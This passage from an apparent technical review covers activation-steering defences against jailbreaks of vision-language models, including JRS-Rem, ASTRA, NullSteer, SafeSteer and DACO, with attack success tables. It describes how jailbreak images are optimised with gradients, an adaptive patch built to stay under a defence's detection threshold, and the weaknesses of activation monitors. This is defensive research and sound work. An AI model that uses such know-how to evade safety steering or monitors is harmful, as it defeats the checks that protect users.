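$$\Delta h = h(I,T) - h(T), \qquad \tilde{s} = \frac{\Delta h \cdot j}{\lVert \Delta h \rVert}$$

The value $\tilde{s}$ was typically above 0.3 for jailbreaks and below 0.1 for ordinary inputs. The paper's defence, JRS-Rem, subtracts $(\Delta h \cdot j)\,j$ from the activation whenever $\tilde{s}$ exceeds 0.2.

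The table shows the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B. In every row, JRS-Rem used a direction computed from 50 answered and 50 refused requests in HADES, a set of 750 harmful text requests with matching images. Wei and colleagues left those requests out of the evaluation.

| Attack | No defence (%) | JRS-Rem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HADES, picture and writing | 84.9 | 12.4 |
| MM-SafetyBench, picture and writing | 81.4 | 11.7 |
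| RedTeam2K, picture and writing | 49.8 | 21.9 |
| HADES, harm only in the image | 67.0 | 35.3 |
| MM-SafetyBench, harm only in the image | 67.2 | 19.1 |
| HADES, rotated images | 63.7 | 9.2 |
| HADES, images optimised with gradients | 76.1 | 11.3 |
| HADES, shuffled text and images | 85.2 | 14.9 |

This is what the shared-state premise predicts, but the attacks are less varied than their names suggest. Five of the eight start from HADES requests, and the rotated images come with the original, openly harmful text. With the defence in place, attacks succeeded most often on HADES requests whose harm was only in the image. These requests differ more from the examples used to obtain $j$ than most of the others do. That weakness may be specific to LLaVA, since the attack success rate for the same requests fell from 67.7% to 3.6% on InternVL-Chat-19B. Newer models also leave less to correct. On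 Qwen3-VL-8B, the first three attacks succeeded between 2.4% and 7.0% of the time without the defence.

Work on text-only models supports the idea that a model can detect harm without refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens. Requests clustered by whether they were harmful at the first position and by whether the model would refuse them at the second. A harmful request that the model answered was closer to the cluster of harmful requests at the first position, but closer to the cluster of accepted requests at the second.

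Zhao and colleagues tested the difference between the harmfulness and refusal directions by appending a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the prompt could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations for a harmless request changed the answer to "Certainly". The answer generally stayed "No" when they added the refusal direction, even though that direction makes the model refuse ordinary requests. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only around 0.1. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong, as Wei and colleagues' account would predict.

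Other jailbreaks seem to work differently. *HARC* (2026) plots prompts by their harmfulness and refusal signals. According to its abstract, jailbreaks suppress one signal or the other, and different classes of attack occupy separable regions of the plot. Its main experiments use the text-only models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, but if VLMs behave the same way, there are at least two jailbreak states, one in which the model doesn't detect the harm and one in which it detects the harm but doesn't refuse. Zou and colleagues and Wei and colleagues may have studied different states.

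Even if jailbreaks produce two different internal states in the model, a representation-level defence might still work, because raising the refusal signal could restore refusal whatever had lowered it. But a defence that steers activations only when it detects harm would miss attacks that hide the harm from the model.

A successful jailbreak that left the activations on the refusal side of $j$ would be direct evidence against a single shared state. A more systematic test would leave out one family of attacks, build a direction from the others, and compare it with a direction built from the omitted family. If only the omitted family's own direction stopped its attacks, the families would not share a state in any sense useful to a defender. A classifier's ability to tell the families apart would not rule out a shared state, because activations also encode the subject of the request and the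 appearance of the image. ASTRA's transfer results are a partial version of the test that leaves out one family.

Wei and colleagues searched for counterexamples by optimising an image patch to jailbreak LLaVA-1.5-7B while keeping $\tilde{s}$ below the threshold. The best patch succeeded on 14% of 100 requests with JRS-Rem running, compared with 12% for a patch optimised without regard to the defence. This is encouraging, but the attacker had to use one patch for all 100 requests, and a failed search doesn't prove that no such input exists. Text-only jailbreaks would be a harder case. JRS-Rem cannot correct them because $\Delta h$ is zero without an image, but researchers could still check where they fall along $j$.

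### How many examples a direction needs

There is fairly good evidence that a defender needs only a few examples. Wei and colleagues drew ten random samples of 50 answered and 50 refused HADES requests, and each gave nearly the same direction as the full dataset. They also computed nine directions, one for each of three image types in three datasets. At layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, every pair had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Replacing the HADES direction with one from MM-SafetyBench or RedTeam2K changed the attack success rate by at most 1.7 percentage points.

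The direction also transferred between kinds of harm. A direction computed only from requests about harming animals reduced the success rate of requests about violence from 92.0% to 14.7%. Financial harm was the hardest category to defend against, with 19.8% to 25.4% of attacks still succeeding.

CMRM's vector also carried over to a different dataset. Liu, Shang and colleagues extracted it from VLSafe and tested it on 330 jailbreak prompts collected online, each with a photograph attached. LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate fell from 21.52% to 6.06%. Wei and colleagues found the version that computes a new vector for each request much less effective. On HADES with picture and writing, it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate only from 84.9% to 74.5%, while ShiftDC lowered it to 72.9%. CMRM also cut the MM-Vet score from 32.1 to 15.3. CMRM may have been weak on HADES because a blank image captures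 the effect of having any image, while the pictures and writing in HADES add harmful content. However, on similar images from MM-SafetyBench, CMRM reduced the rate for ShareGPT4V from 73.1% to 12.3%.

A stable direction can still be incomplete. If a dataset contains two kinds of jailbreak, their average lies between them, and another sample from the same dataset will give the same average. So although repeated sampling shows that 50 examples are enough to estimate the mean, those examples may not cover every mechanism. Several papers report more than one refusal direction in text-only models, and one of them, by Wollschläger and colleagues, describes cones of such directions. Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors often generalise unreliably.

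### Detecting harm and controlling refusal

Even if a direction separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, pushing activations along it may not change the answer. A simplified model shows why. Suppose that a model's tendency to refuse is $R = w \cdot h$, for some fixed vector $w$. Adding $\alpha d$ to the activation changes it by

$$R(h + \alpha d) - R(h) = \alpha\,(w \cdot d)$$

A direction $d$ is good for detection if $d \cdot h$ differs between harmful and harmless requests, and good for steering if $w \cdot d$ is large. In a space with thousands of dimensions, $d$ can be an excellent detector even when $w \cdot d$ is close to zero.

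In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that a direction in a model's activations can detect a property perfectly but fail to steer the model as intended. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small text-only model, about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. A difference-in-means direction did too, but adding it to the activations made the model invent more answers and decline fewer questions. Another direction, built from the model's output vocabulary, detected invented things almost perfectly, although its cosine similarity with the difference-in-means direction was only 0.11. Many quite different directions can therefore serve as detectors, and their accuracy does not show which will work for steering.

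That experiment concerned made-up facts. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, tested the same gap on harm in VLMs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse requests that are harmful only when image and text are combined. They then compared each harmful pair with versions that replaced the image, the question or both with harmless ones, and used nine standard methods to find directions that separate the harmful pairs from these versions. They removed those directions from layers 14 to 27 while the model answered 80 harmful requests. Before the removal, it answered 76.2% of them safely. If a direction carried the refusals, removing it should make the model comply in well-formed text. The table shows some of the results.

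| What they removed | Detection (AUROC) | Coherent answers (%) | Change in safe answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four random directions | 0.678 | 95.4 | −10.5 |
| Four directions from repeated linear classifiers (INLP) | 1.000 | 99.3 | −2.5 |
| Logistic classifier's direction | 1.000 | 98.8 | −7.5 |
| Difference in means | 0.829 | 99.1 | −11.7 |
| Mean of the per-item differences (CAA) | 0.829 | 99.6 | −5.0 |
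| All linear traces of the label (LEACE) | 0.865 | 5.5 | −26.3 |
| Main axes of the per-item differences (RePE) | 0.805 | 40.4 | −45.0 |

The perfect detectors had less effect than random directions. The methods at the bottom of the table made many more answers unsafe, but mostly by wrecking the text. The experiment is small and noisy, and the effects of difference in means and CAA differ by almost seven points even though the two methods compute nearly the same direction here. But none of the perfect detectors came close to controlling refusal. Lee and colleagues found a direction that controlled it, but they derived it from the model's outputs.

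Adding refusal, as a defender wants to do, may be easier than removing it, as an attacker wants to do. If a model can come to refuse in several ways, an attacker who blocks one still faces the others, while a defender may only need to strengthen one. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, adding the harmfulness direction made text-only models refuse harmless instructions, even though that direction has low similarity to the refusal direction. Lee and colleagues' result is therefore weaker evidence against steering as a defence than it first appears, although Galeone and colleagues' result shows that adding a detector can backfire.

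Wei and colleagues provide the best evidence that changing the activations can work. On HADES with picture and writing, removing half of the movement along $j$ reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 84.9% to 46.2%, and removing all of it reduced the rate to 12.4%. Removing the same amount along a random direction left the rate at 84.2%. They also took harmful requests that the model had refused and pushed their activations along $j$. The model then answered 67.7% to 80.1% of them, depending on the strength of the push, but at most 1.6% after a push of the same size in a random direction.

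Wei and colleagues' choice of examples may explain why $j$ worked where Lee and colleagues' detectors did not. Wei and colleagues compared harmful requests that the model answered with harmful requests that it refused, so the two groups differed mainly in the model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues compared harmful with harmless inputs, so most of their methods relied on differences in content. The standard refusal direction mixes content and behaviour, because it comes from comparing refused harmful requests with accepted harmless ones. A defender who wants to control refusal should probably choose examples that differ only in whether the model refused.

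Even the value of activations for detection is disputed. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness signal. On Qwen2 it classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. But *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares activation monitors with the model's own refusals across 15 models and finds that the monitors do no better at the same false-alarm rate. Its survey of earlier work also notes that such monitors generalise poorly.

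Acting on activations also doesn't guarantee more control than writing a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two text-only Gemma models bring a given concept into their answers. Difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, but prompting beat every other method at steering. However, *AxBench* has no attacker trying to override the prompt, and according to the generalisation argument, the main advantage of acting on activations is resistance to attack.

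Safety prompts also work by changing activations, but less selectively. Zou and colleagues found that in most layers, AdaShield's prompt moved both safe and unsafe inputs towards the harmful side of $s$. This fits Long and colleagues' finding that safety prompts make a model refuse more requests of all kinds. ShiftDC adjusts each input's activations according to its caption, so it should cause fewer needless refusals. In Zou and colleagues' tests, the share of harmless inputs that the models classified as unsafe rose by at most 1.6 percentage points. But those inputs came from MME, MM-Vet and LLaVA's training data, so they are a weak test of over-refusal.

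## Steering activations during generation

The simplest form of steering moves every activation by the same amount. A defender who has a direction $v$ pointing towards harmful answers picks a layer and changes each activation $h$ there to

$$h' = h - a\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Dividing by the length of $v$ makes $a$ the distance moved. Adding a refusal direction works the same way with the sign reversed.

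This formula applies the same shift to the model's activations for every request, whether the question is about index funds or laundering money. A shift large enough to stop the most effective jailbreaks will also make the model refuse harmless requests that it was already close to refusing.

Adding a fixed steering vector can also make answers worse without causing refusals, because a direction estimated from data overlaps with directions the model uses for other purposes. *DACO* (Luo, Yang and colleagues) tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B by adding ten directions for desirable concepts and subtracting ten for undesirable ones. Accuracy on MMMU, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, fell from 54.6% to 44.1%.

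### How ASTRA finds its direction

Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, designed ASTRA to steer activations strongly for harmful inputs and little or not at all for harmless ones. They build a steering vector in advance from jailbreak images and use a formula to set the steering strength for each token the model generates.

They started with 16 ordinary photographs and turned each into a perturbation attack with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly shifts the pixels in whichever direction makes a harmful answer more likely, while keeping each colour value within a limit $\epsilon$ of the original. With $\epsilon = 16/255$, no colour value on the usual 0 to 255 scale changes by more than 16. They also made versions with limits of 32/255 and 64/255, and with no limit.

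Only some of an image's tokens contribute much to the jailbreak. ASTRA finds them by trial and error:

1. Mask a random subset of the image tokens. A vector $g$ records the result, with a 1 for each token kept and a 0 for each token masked.
2. Pair the masked image with a harmful instruction and compute $f(g)$, the log probability that the model gives an answer beginning with "Sure".
3. Repeat this 96 times with different masks.
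4. Fit a linear model that predicts $f(g)$ from $g$. Each token's weight estimates how much its presence helps the jailbreak.
5. Select the 15 tokens with the highest weights.

An image can easily have 256 tokens, so 96 measurements are too few for ordinary regression to give a unique set of weights. Wang, Wang and Zhang used Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values:

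$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{96}\bigl(f(g_i) - b - w \cdot g_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which suits a problem where a few tokens are mostly responsible for the jailbreak. But a linear model assumes that tokens contribute independently, so its weights will describe the effect poorly if two tokens cause a jailbreak only in combination.

The steering vector is the mean difference that the selected tokens make to the last token's activation at layer $\ell$:

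$$v^{\ell} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\bigl[h^{\ell}(x) - h^{\ell}(\mathrm{Mask}(x))\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the set of jailbreak images and $\mathrm{Mask}(x)$ is image $x$ without its 15 selected tokens. Both activations come from a prompt with an empty user query, so the vector doesn't depend on the wording of any one harmful request. ASTRA uses this average unchanged, whereas SPO-VLM refines its steering vectors with preference optimisation.

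### Deciding how far to push

One way to avoid steering on harmless inputs is to steer only when the activation has a positive cosine with $v$. This fails if the activations for all inputs cluster around a point far from the origin, because they then lie in roughly the same direction from the origin and have similar cosines with $v$.

Wang, Wang and Zhang therefore measure the angle from the centre of the cluster. They estimate this centre, $h_0$, by averaging the activations of generated tokens, and then apply

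$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max\bigl(\cos(h - h_0,\, v)\,\lVert h \rVert,\ 0\bigr)\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

As a two-dimensional example, let $v = (1,0)$ and $h_0 = (3,4)$. The activations $(6,8)$ and $(2.4,3.2)$ point in the same direction, so both have a cosine of 0.6 with $v$. Subtracting $h_0$ gives $(3,4)$ and $(-0.6,-0.8)$, whose cosines with $v$ are 0.6 and −0.6. Steering leaves the second activation unchanged because its cosine is negative after the subtraction. The first activation has length 10, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ it moves by $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 10 = 3$, from $(6,8)$ to $(3,8)$.

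In this example, the first activation ends up with the same component along $v$ as $h_0$. Wang, Wang and Zhang used far higher strengths, from 5 to 15. At those strengths, the formula reverses the harmful component of $h - h_0$ rather than just removing it, unless $h - h_0$ is at least five times as long as $h$.

High strengths can also affect harmless inputs, because the formula steers any activation with a positive cosine. With $\alpha = 10$, a cosine of 0.02 moves an activation by a fifth of its length. A harmless answer avoids steering only if its activations fall on the right side of $h_0$, which comes from a narrow sample of answers to "What is the image about?" for 21 photographs. Answers to a mathematics question could have quite different activations, and nothing in the method ensures that they avoid steering.

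ASTRA steers the activations of generated tokens but not those of prompt tokens. Taken literally, this means that steering does not affect the first token of the answer, because the model predicts that token from the activations at the last prompt token.

Wang, Wang and Zhang tested the parts of the method separately on Qwen2-VL-7B. In the table, "whole image" means a vector computed by comparing the jailbreak image with an empty one, without selecting tokens. They measured the toxicity score on prompts meant to elicit abusive text, and the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful instructions.

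| Steering vector | Uses $h_0$ | Toxicity, $\epsilon$ = 16/255 (%) | Toxicity, no limit (%) | ASR, $\epsilon$ = 16/255 (%) | ASR, no limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.50 | 53.43 | 67.27 | 76.36 |
| Random noise | Yes | 44.10 | 55.10 | 64.55 | 76.36 |
| Whole image | No | 42.60 | 29.53 | 60.91 | 75.45 |
| Selected tokens | No | 40.49 | 10.50 | 50.00 | 72.73 |
| Whole image | Yes | 37.70 | 5.24 | 46.82 | 22.73 |
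| Selected tokens | Yes | 15.52 | 0.07 | 6.06 | 15.45 |

Calibration with $h_0$ and token selection both help, and they work much better together than separately. Token selection matters most when the perturbation is small. For example, the model still recognises the lizard in a lightly perturbed photograph of one, so comparing the photograph with an empty image probably yields a vector that partly represents the lizard. When the perturbation is unlimited, the attack accounts for more of the difference between the two images, and the whole-image vector works nearly as well as one from selected tokens.

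### What ASTRA does to ordinary answers

Steering away from harm doesn't always produce a refusal. In one of Wang, Wang and Zhang's examples, LLaVA-1.5 receives a perturbed photograph and a request for a plan to manipulate stock prices. The model writes the plan when undefended, but with ASTRA it describes a lizard on a branch and suggests that someone may have manipulated the picture. In another example, it breaks off mid-word and starts describing a lizard. These answers are harmless, but they show that steering can disrupt the model's interpretation of the request. LLaVA's perplexity on perturbation jailbreaks also rose from 3.68 to 8.59, meaning its text became less predictable.

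Such disruption would be a serious problem if it also affected ordinary questions. The next table shows each score without ASTRA, then with it. MMBench has multiple-choice questions about images, and the XSTest column shows the percentage of 250 safe prompts that the model answered.

| Model | MM-Vet | MMBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 19.40 / 20.62 | 35.90 / 35.82 | 87.60 / 87.60 |
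| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 32.62 / 30.55 | 72.94 / 73.23 | 98.00 / 98.80 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.13 / 48.66 | 78.00 / 78.69 | 73.60 / 74.00 |

The largest loss is two points, for LLaVA on MM-Vet. Steering by a fixed amount, however, lowered MM-Vet scores at strengths that stopped attacks on MiniGPT-4 and Qwen2-VL. But the test sets are small, with 100 items from MM-Vet and 200 from MMBench. The XSTest scores are also based on string matching, so an irrelevant answer, such as a description of a lizard, could count as compliance.

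A later test found a larger loss of performance. In *SafeSteer*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared ASTRA with their own method on MM-Vet. ASTRA lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 28.1 to 25.3, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 52.6 to 50.1 and MiniGPT-4-7B's from 23.3 to 19.7. MiniGPT-4's score on the mathematics questions fell from 14.6 to zero. This might reflect the narrow choice of $h_0$, although Zeng and colleagues used different model sizes and may have tuned ASTRA less carefully than its inventors did.

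ASTRA's clearest advantage over methods that check or rewrite is speed. Wang, Wang and Zhang measured the average time per generated token in milliseconds:

| Defence | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 173.19 | 40.68 | 27.43 |
| ASTRA | 173.77 | 40.69 | 27.98 |
| ECSO | 457.55 | 116.44 | 70.22 |
| JailGuard | 1557.98 | 366.02 | 245.42 |

JailGuard takes nine times as long as the undefended model because it generates nine answers. ECSO takes about 2.5 to 3 times as long. ASTRA adds at most 2% to the time, since it only needs a dot product and a vector subtraction at one layer. Zeng and colleagues found a bigger difference when they timed whole answers on MM-Vet, which took 2.52 seconds with ASTRA and 1.71 without. Some of that difference could come from longer answers, which a per-token measurement doesn't capture.

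### Protecting harmless activations with a projection

ASTRA gives no guarantee that a harmless activation will stay where it is. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, propose a method called NullSteer that does, for a limited set of activations. It replaces the steering vector with a matrix $\Delta$, so that the push depends on the activation itself:

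$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h$$

The defender collects activations from harmless inputs as the columns of a matrix $H_b$ and requires that $\Delta H_b = 0$. To meet this requirement, NullSteer finds the directions in which the sampled activations have no component, or almost none. These are the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^{\top}$ whose eigenvalues are zero or close to it. With those eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat{U}$, the method sets

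$$P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}, \qquad \Delta = \tilde{\Delta}P$$

$P$ removes any component in the space spanned by the harmless samples. For any harmless sample $h_b$, $P h_b = 0$, so $\Delta h_b = 0$ whatever the value of $\tilde{\Delta}$. If $\hat{U}$ includes directions with small but non-zero eigenvalues, both are only approximately zero. *AlphaSteer* (2025) had already used the same constraint to steer models towards refusing malicious prompts.

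The guarantee covers only linear combinations of the sampled activations. Suppose that activations have three dimensions and the harmless samples are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. $P$ then keeps only the third coordinate. Steering does not change a new harmless input with activation $(6,8,0)$, but it can change one with activation $(6,8,1)$, because $P$ maps that activation to $(0,0,1)$, which $\tilde{\Delta}$ can act on.

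Real activations have thousands of dimensions. Zhu and colleagues found that utility stopped improving once they had about eight harmless samples, which can span at most eight of those dimensions. Nearly every new input will have some component outside that space, and the method changes this component using $\tilde{\Delta}$, which it fits to malicious examples. If a harmless input's component resembles those of the malicious examples, the method will push the input towards refusal. This is more likely for a nurse's question about overdoses than for a question about a bus timetable.

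That makes eight samples hard to interpret as evidence for the guarantee. The benchmark scores may remain stable mainly because ordinary questions about images have little in common with the attacks used for fitting. If so, the projection contributes less to that stability than the theory suggests.

### A sign error in the objective

To fit $\tilde{\Delta}$, Zhu and colleagues collect malicious activations $H_m$ and matching activations $R$ from cases where the model refused. They also compute $V$, the change in each malicious activation when they restore the masked image tokens, much as ASTRA does. The published objective is

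$$\min_{\tilde{\Delta}}\ \lVert \tilde{\Delta}PH_m - R \rVert_F^2 + \alpha\lVert \tilde{\Delta}P \rVert_F^2 + \beta\lVert \tilde{\Delta}PH_m - V \rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term makes the push resemble $R$, and the second keeps the matrix small. Zhu and colleagues describe the third as suppressing harmful directions, but as printed it does the opposite. The term is smallest when the push equals $V$, and $V$ points towards the jailbreak. Their solution repeats the problem, since it contains $R + \beta V$ where suppression would require $R - \beta V$.

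(That solution is also not the exact minimum of the objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\tilde{\Delta} = (R + \beta V)H_m^{\top}P\,\bigl[(1+\beta)PH_mH_m^{\top}P + \alpha P\bigr]^{+}$$

where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse. The paper has $PH_mH_m^{\top}P + (\alpha+\beta)P$ in the brackets instead. The sign of $V$ is the same either way.)

The experiments probably used a different sign for $V$ from the one in the paper. When Zhu and colleagues dropped the refusal term and kept the $V$ term, the attack success rate on MiniGPT-4 was 8.57%, close to the full method's 7.32%. If the $V$ term had pushed activations towards jailbreaks, as the paper's sign implies, the rate should have been much higher. The sign of $V$ is worth checking before implementing NullSteer from the paper.

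### NullSteer's utility

On the three benchmarks used for ASTRA, NullSteer scores the same or slightly higher on every model. The largest gain over ASTRA is 0.65 points, for LLaVA on MM-Vet, where its score of 31.20 is still below the undefended model's 32.62. On XSTest the gain is at most half a point, or about one prompt in 250. NullSteer's attack success rates on perturbation jailbreaks are also lower than ASTRA's, by up to about 2.5 points. These results are consistent with a small improvement, but they don't establish one. NullSteer is about as fast as ASTRA, at 27.66 milliseconds per token on Qwen2-VL. (The paper's average across models, 8.43 milliseconds, must be a mistake, because it is lower than all three of the figures being averaged.)

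Average scores like these can hide the errors that the projection is most likely to make. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested four steering methods, including AlphaSteer, on text prompts designed to expose such errors. For each jailbreak that had worked on a model, they generated ten similar but harmless prompts. Five kept the structure of the harmful prompt, and five reused its alarming words in a harmless context. Steering could make a model refuse many more of these harmless prompts while barely changing its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The closest equivalent in Zhu and colleagues' evaluation is XSTest, which contains no images.

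AlphaSteer can also affect MMLU accuracy. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compares it with its own method, which scales the steering at each token by a single number. AlphaSteer had the worse trade-off with MMLU accuracy on all three models tested, most clearly on Qwen 2.5 7B. The comparison comes from a competitor, but it shows that a null-space constraint doesn't ensure good utility in practice.

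### Adapting the strength or the concepts

SafeSteer uses a classifier to set the strength and sign of the steering. It first runs the input with and without a safety prefix, such as one beginning "As an AI assistant", and takes the difference between the activations as a raw steering vector. It then amplifies the part of this vector that lies along the five main directions of variation among raw vectors from earlier inputs, and weakens the rest, which may be noise.

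Meanwhile, the classifier reads the last token's activations from several layers and estimates the probability $p$ that the input is malicious. The strength is

$$\alpha = \alpha_{\mathrm{init}}(2p - 1)$$

With $\alpha_{\mathrm{init}} = 1$, SafeSteer steers towards safety with a strength of 1 when the classifier is certain that an input is malicious ($p = 1$), and doesn't steer at all when $p = 0.5$. Below 0.5 the strength is negative, so SafeSteer pushes the model away from the safe direction to make its answer more informative. This is risky because if a new jailbreak fools the classifier into giving $p = 0.1$, the defence steers with a strength of −0.8 and may help the attacker.

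Zeng and colleagues report AUROCs of at least 0.993 for the classifier, but the harmless inputs in that test were MM-Vet questions. Distinguishing "What is the total price?" from a jailbreak is much easier than distinguishing a harmless question about poison from a harmful one.

Their main experiment used 40 requests about illegal activities in eight forms, including FigStep and several perturbation attacks. They added SafeSteer's components to LLaVA-1.5-7B one at a time:

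| Configuration | ASR (%) | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62.8 | 28.1 |
| Safety prefix on every input | 21.2 | 9.2 |
| Safety prefix only when the classifier detects harm | 21.2 | 27.8 |
| Raw steering vector added | 13.4 | 28.0 |
| Cleaned steering vector | 10.9 | 29.7 |
| Strength adjusted by $p$ | 5.9 | 29.8 |

The safety prefix accounts for almost three quarters of the reduction in ASR, so SafeSteer is a prompt-level defence as much as a representation-level one. The classifier mainly preserves utility by stopping the prefix from ruining ordinary answers. Steering then prevents most of the attacks that still succeed. ASTRA's ASR in the same experiment was 9.7%.

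DACO adapts which concepts it removes. Luo and colleagues took about 15,000 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. For each concept, they found 50 captioned images that express it and 50 that don't, and used the difference between the two sets' mean activations as the concept's direction. A stronger VLM labelled each concept desirable or undesirable.

These directions are the starting point for training a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. DACO labels the learned directions by how close they are to the average desirable or undesirable concept. When a request arrives, the autoencoder gives each learned direction $d_i$ a coefficient $c_i$, and DACO changes the activation $z$ to

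$$\hat{z} = z - \sum_{i \in \mathrm{undesirable}} c_i d_i + \gamma \sum_{i \in \mathrm{desirable}} d_i$$

For one request about hacking a computer, the directions with the largest coefficients included ones close to "computer system", "violence" and "aggressiveness". DACO could remove the last two and keep the first, which would also be needed to answer a harmless question about computers.

Only the first sum depends on the input, however. The second adds the same vector to every activation, as a fixed push does. Consistent with this, raising $\gamma$ made the models safer but lowered their MMMU scores. At the chosen setting of 0.7, MMMU accuracy fell from 54.6% to 52.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 66.3% to 62.0% for InternVL3.5-8B. Each drop is less than half of what Luo and colleagues measured for the fixed push on the same model.

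DACO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's safety score on JailbreakV-28K from 0.543 to 0.841, where 1 means a separate model judged every answer safe. On MOSSBench, which tests over-refusal better than MMMU does, the model refused 9% of the harmless requests with no defence, 11% with DACO, 18% with the fixed push and 22% with a safety prompt. In one case, the user asked for a travel brochure about a beach, and the image showed cigarettes. With DACO, the model commented on the harms of smoking and then wrote the brochure, whereas with the fixed push it only talked about smoking.

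The autoencoder takes little time, but DACO steers five layers and increased the time per token by 14.62%. In the same software, the fixed push added 10.82%, much more than ASTRA's 2% or less. Timings from different papers therefore depend as much on the code as on the methods.

### Choosing the layer and getting access

All four VLM methods steer near the middle of the language model. ASTRA and NullSteer use layer 20 in 13B models and layer 14 in 7B models. Zeng and colleagues tried a range of layers on LLaVA-1.5-7B and got the lowest ASR and the highest MM-Vet score near layer 15. Luo and colleagues chose layers 15 to 19, which they describe as roughly 50% to 70% of the way through the network.

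The usual explanation for steering the middle layers is that they already represent the meaning of the request and leave enough later layers for the change to take effect. On this account, early layers are still combining the image with the text, so steering there can disrupt how the model processes both. By the last layers, the content of the answer is largely determined, and steering may damage the wording without changing that content. Wang, Wang and Zhang's test on MiniGPT-4 supports this explanation only in part, because they could also shift the meaning of the model's answers by steering some of the final layers.

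A defender also has to choose the steering strength and the number of tokens to steer. Zeng and colleagues got the best balance on LLaVA by steering only the first 30 tokens, since steering more reduced utility and added little safety. DACO steers the first 50. Both settings need separate validation data, which ASTRA uses to choose its steering strength, because tuning them on the test attacks would make a defence look better than it is.

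Like other representation-level defences, steering needs access to the model's internals, and ASTRA also needs gradients to create its jailbreak images. A defender has to rebuild the vectors for each new model, because a direction in one model's activation space need not have the same meaning in another's.

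## Refining steering vectors with preference optimisation

ASTRA builds its steering vector by averaging differences between activations, as most other steering methods do. This calculation doesn't measure how the vector changes the model's answers, so the vector may detect harm well but fail to control refusal. Preference optimisation can select a vector by its effect on those answers. It uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers normally use it to adjust a model's weights, but they can also keep the weights fixed and train only a steering vector.

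### Learning from preferred and rejected answers

The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt $x$, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model $r$, which should give the preferred answer $y_w$ a higher score than the rejected answer $y_l$. Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-wise Alignment*, use the standard loss:

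$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the loss shrinks as the gap between the two scores grows.

The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO keeps track of two quantities for each answer $y$:

$$K = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad A = R - V(x)$$

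$K$ is the answer's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability before the update. $R$ is the reward, and $V(x)$ is the reward that a second network, the critic, predicts for that prompt. The advantage $A$ is positive if the answer did better than predicted. PPO maximises

$$\min\bigl(K A,\ \mathrm{clip}(K,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose that an answer earns a reward of 0.8 when the critic predicted 0.3, so $A = 0.5$, and that $\epsilon = 0.2$. Raising $K$ from 1 to 1.2 increases the objective from 0.5 to 0.6, but raising it further adds nothing. Clipping therefore discourages large changes in a single update.

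Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a reward model nor a critic. It trains on the pairs themselves:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before training, and $\beta$ controls how closely the trained model stays to it.

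### Training a vector on pairs of answers

In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted DPO to steering vectors in text-only models. They designed their method, BiPO, to address a weakness they found in CAA. To build a vector for a trait such as wealth-seeking, CAA takes multiple-choice questions, appends the letter of one answer or the other, and averages the difference in activations at that letter.

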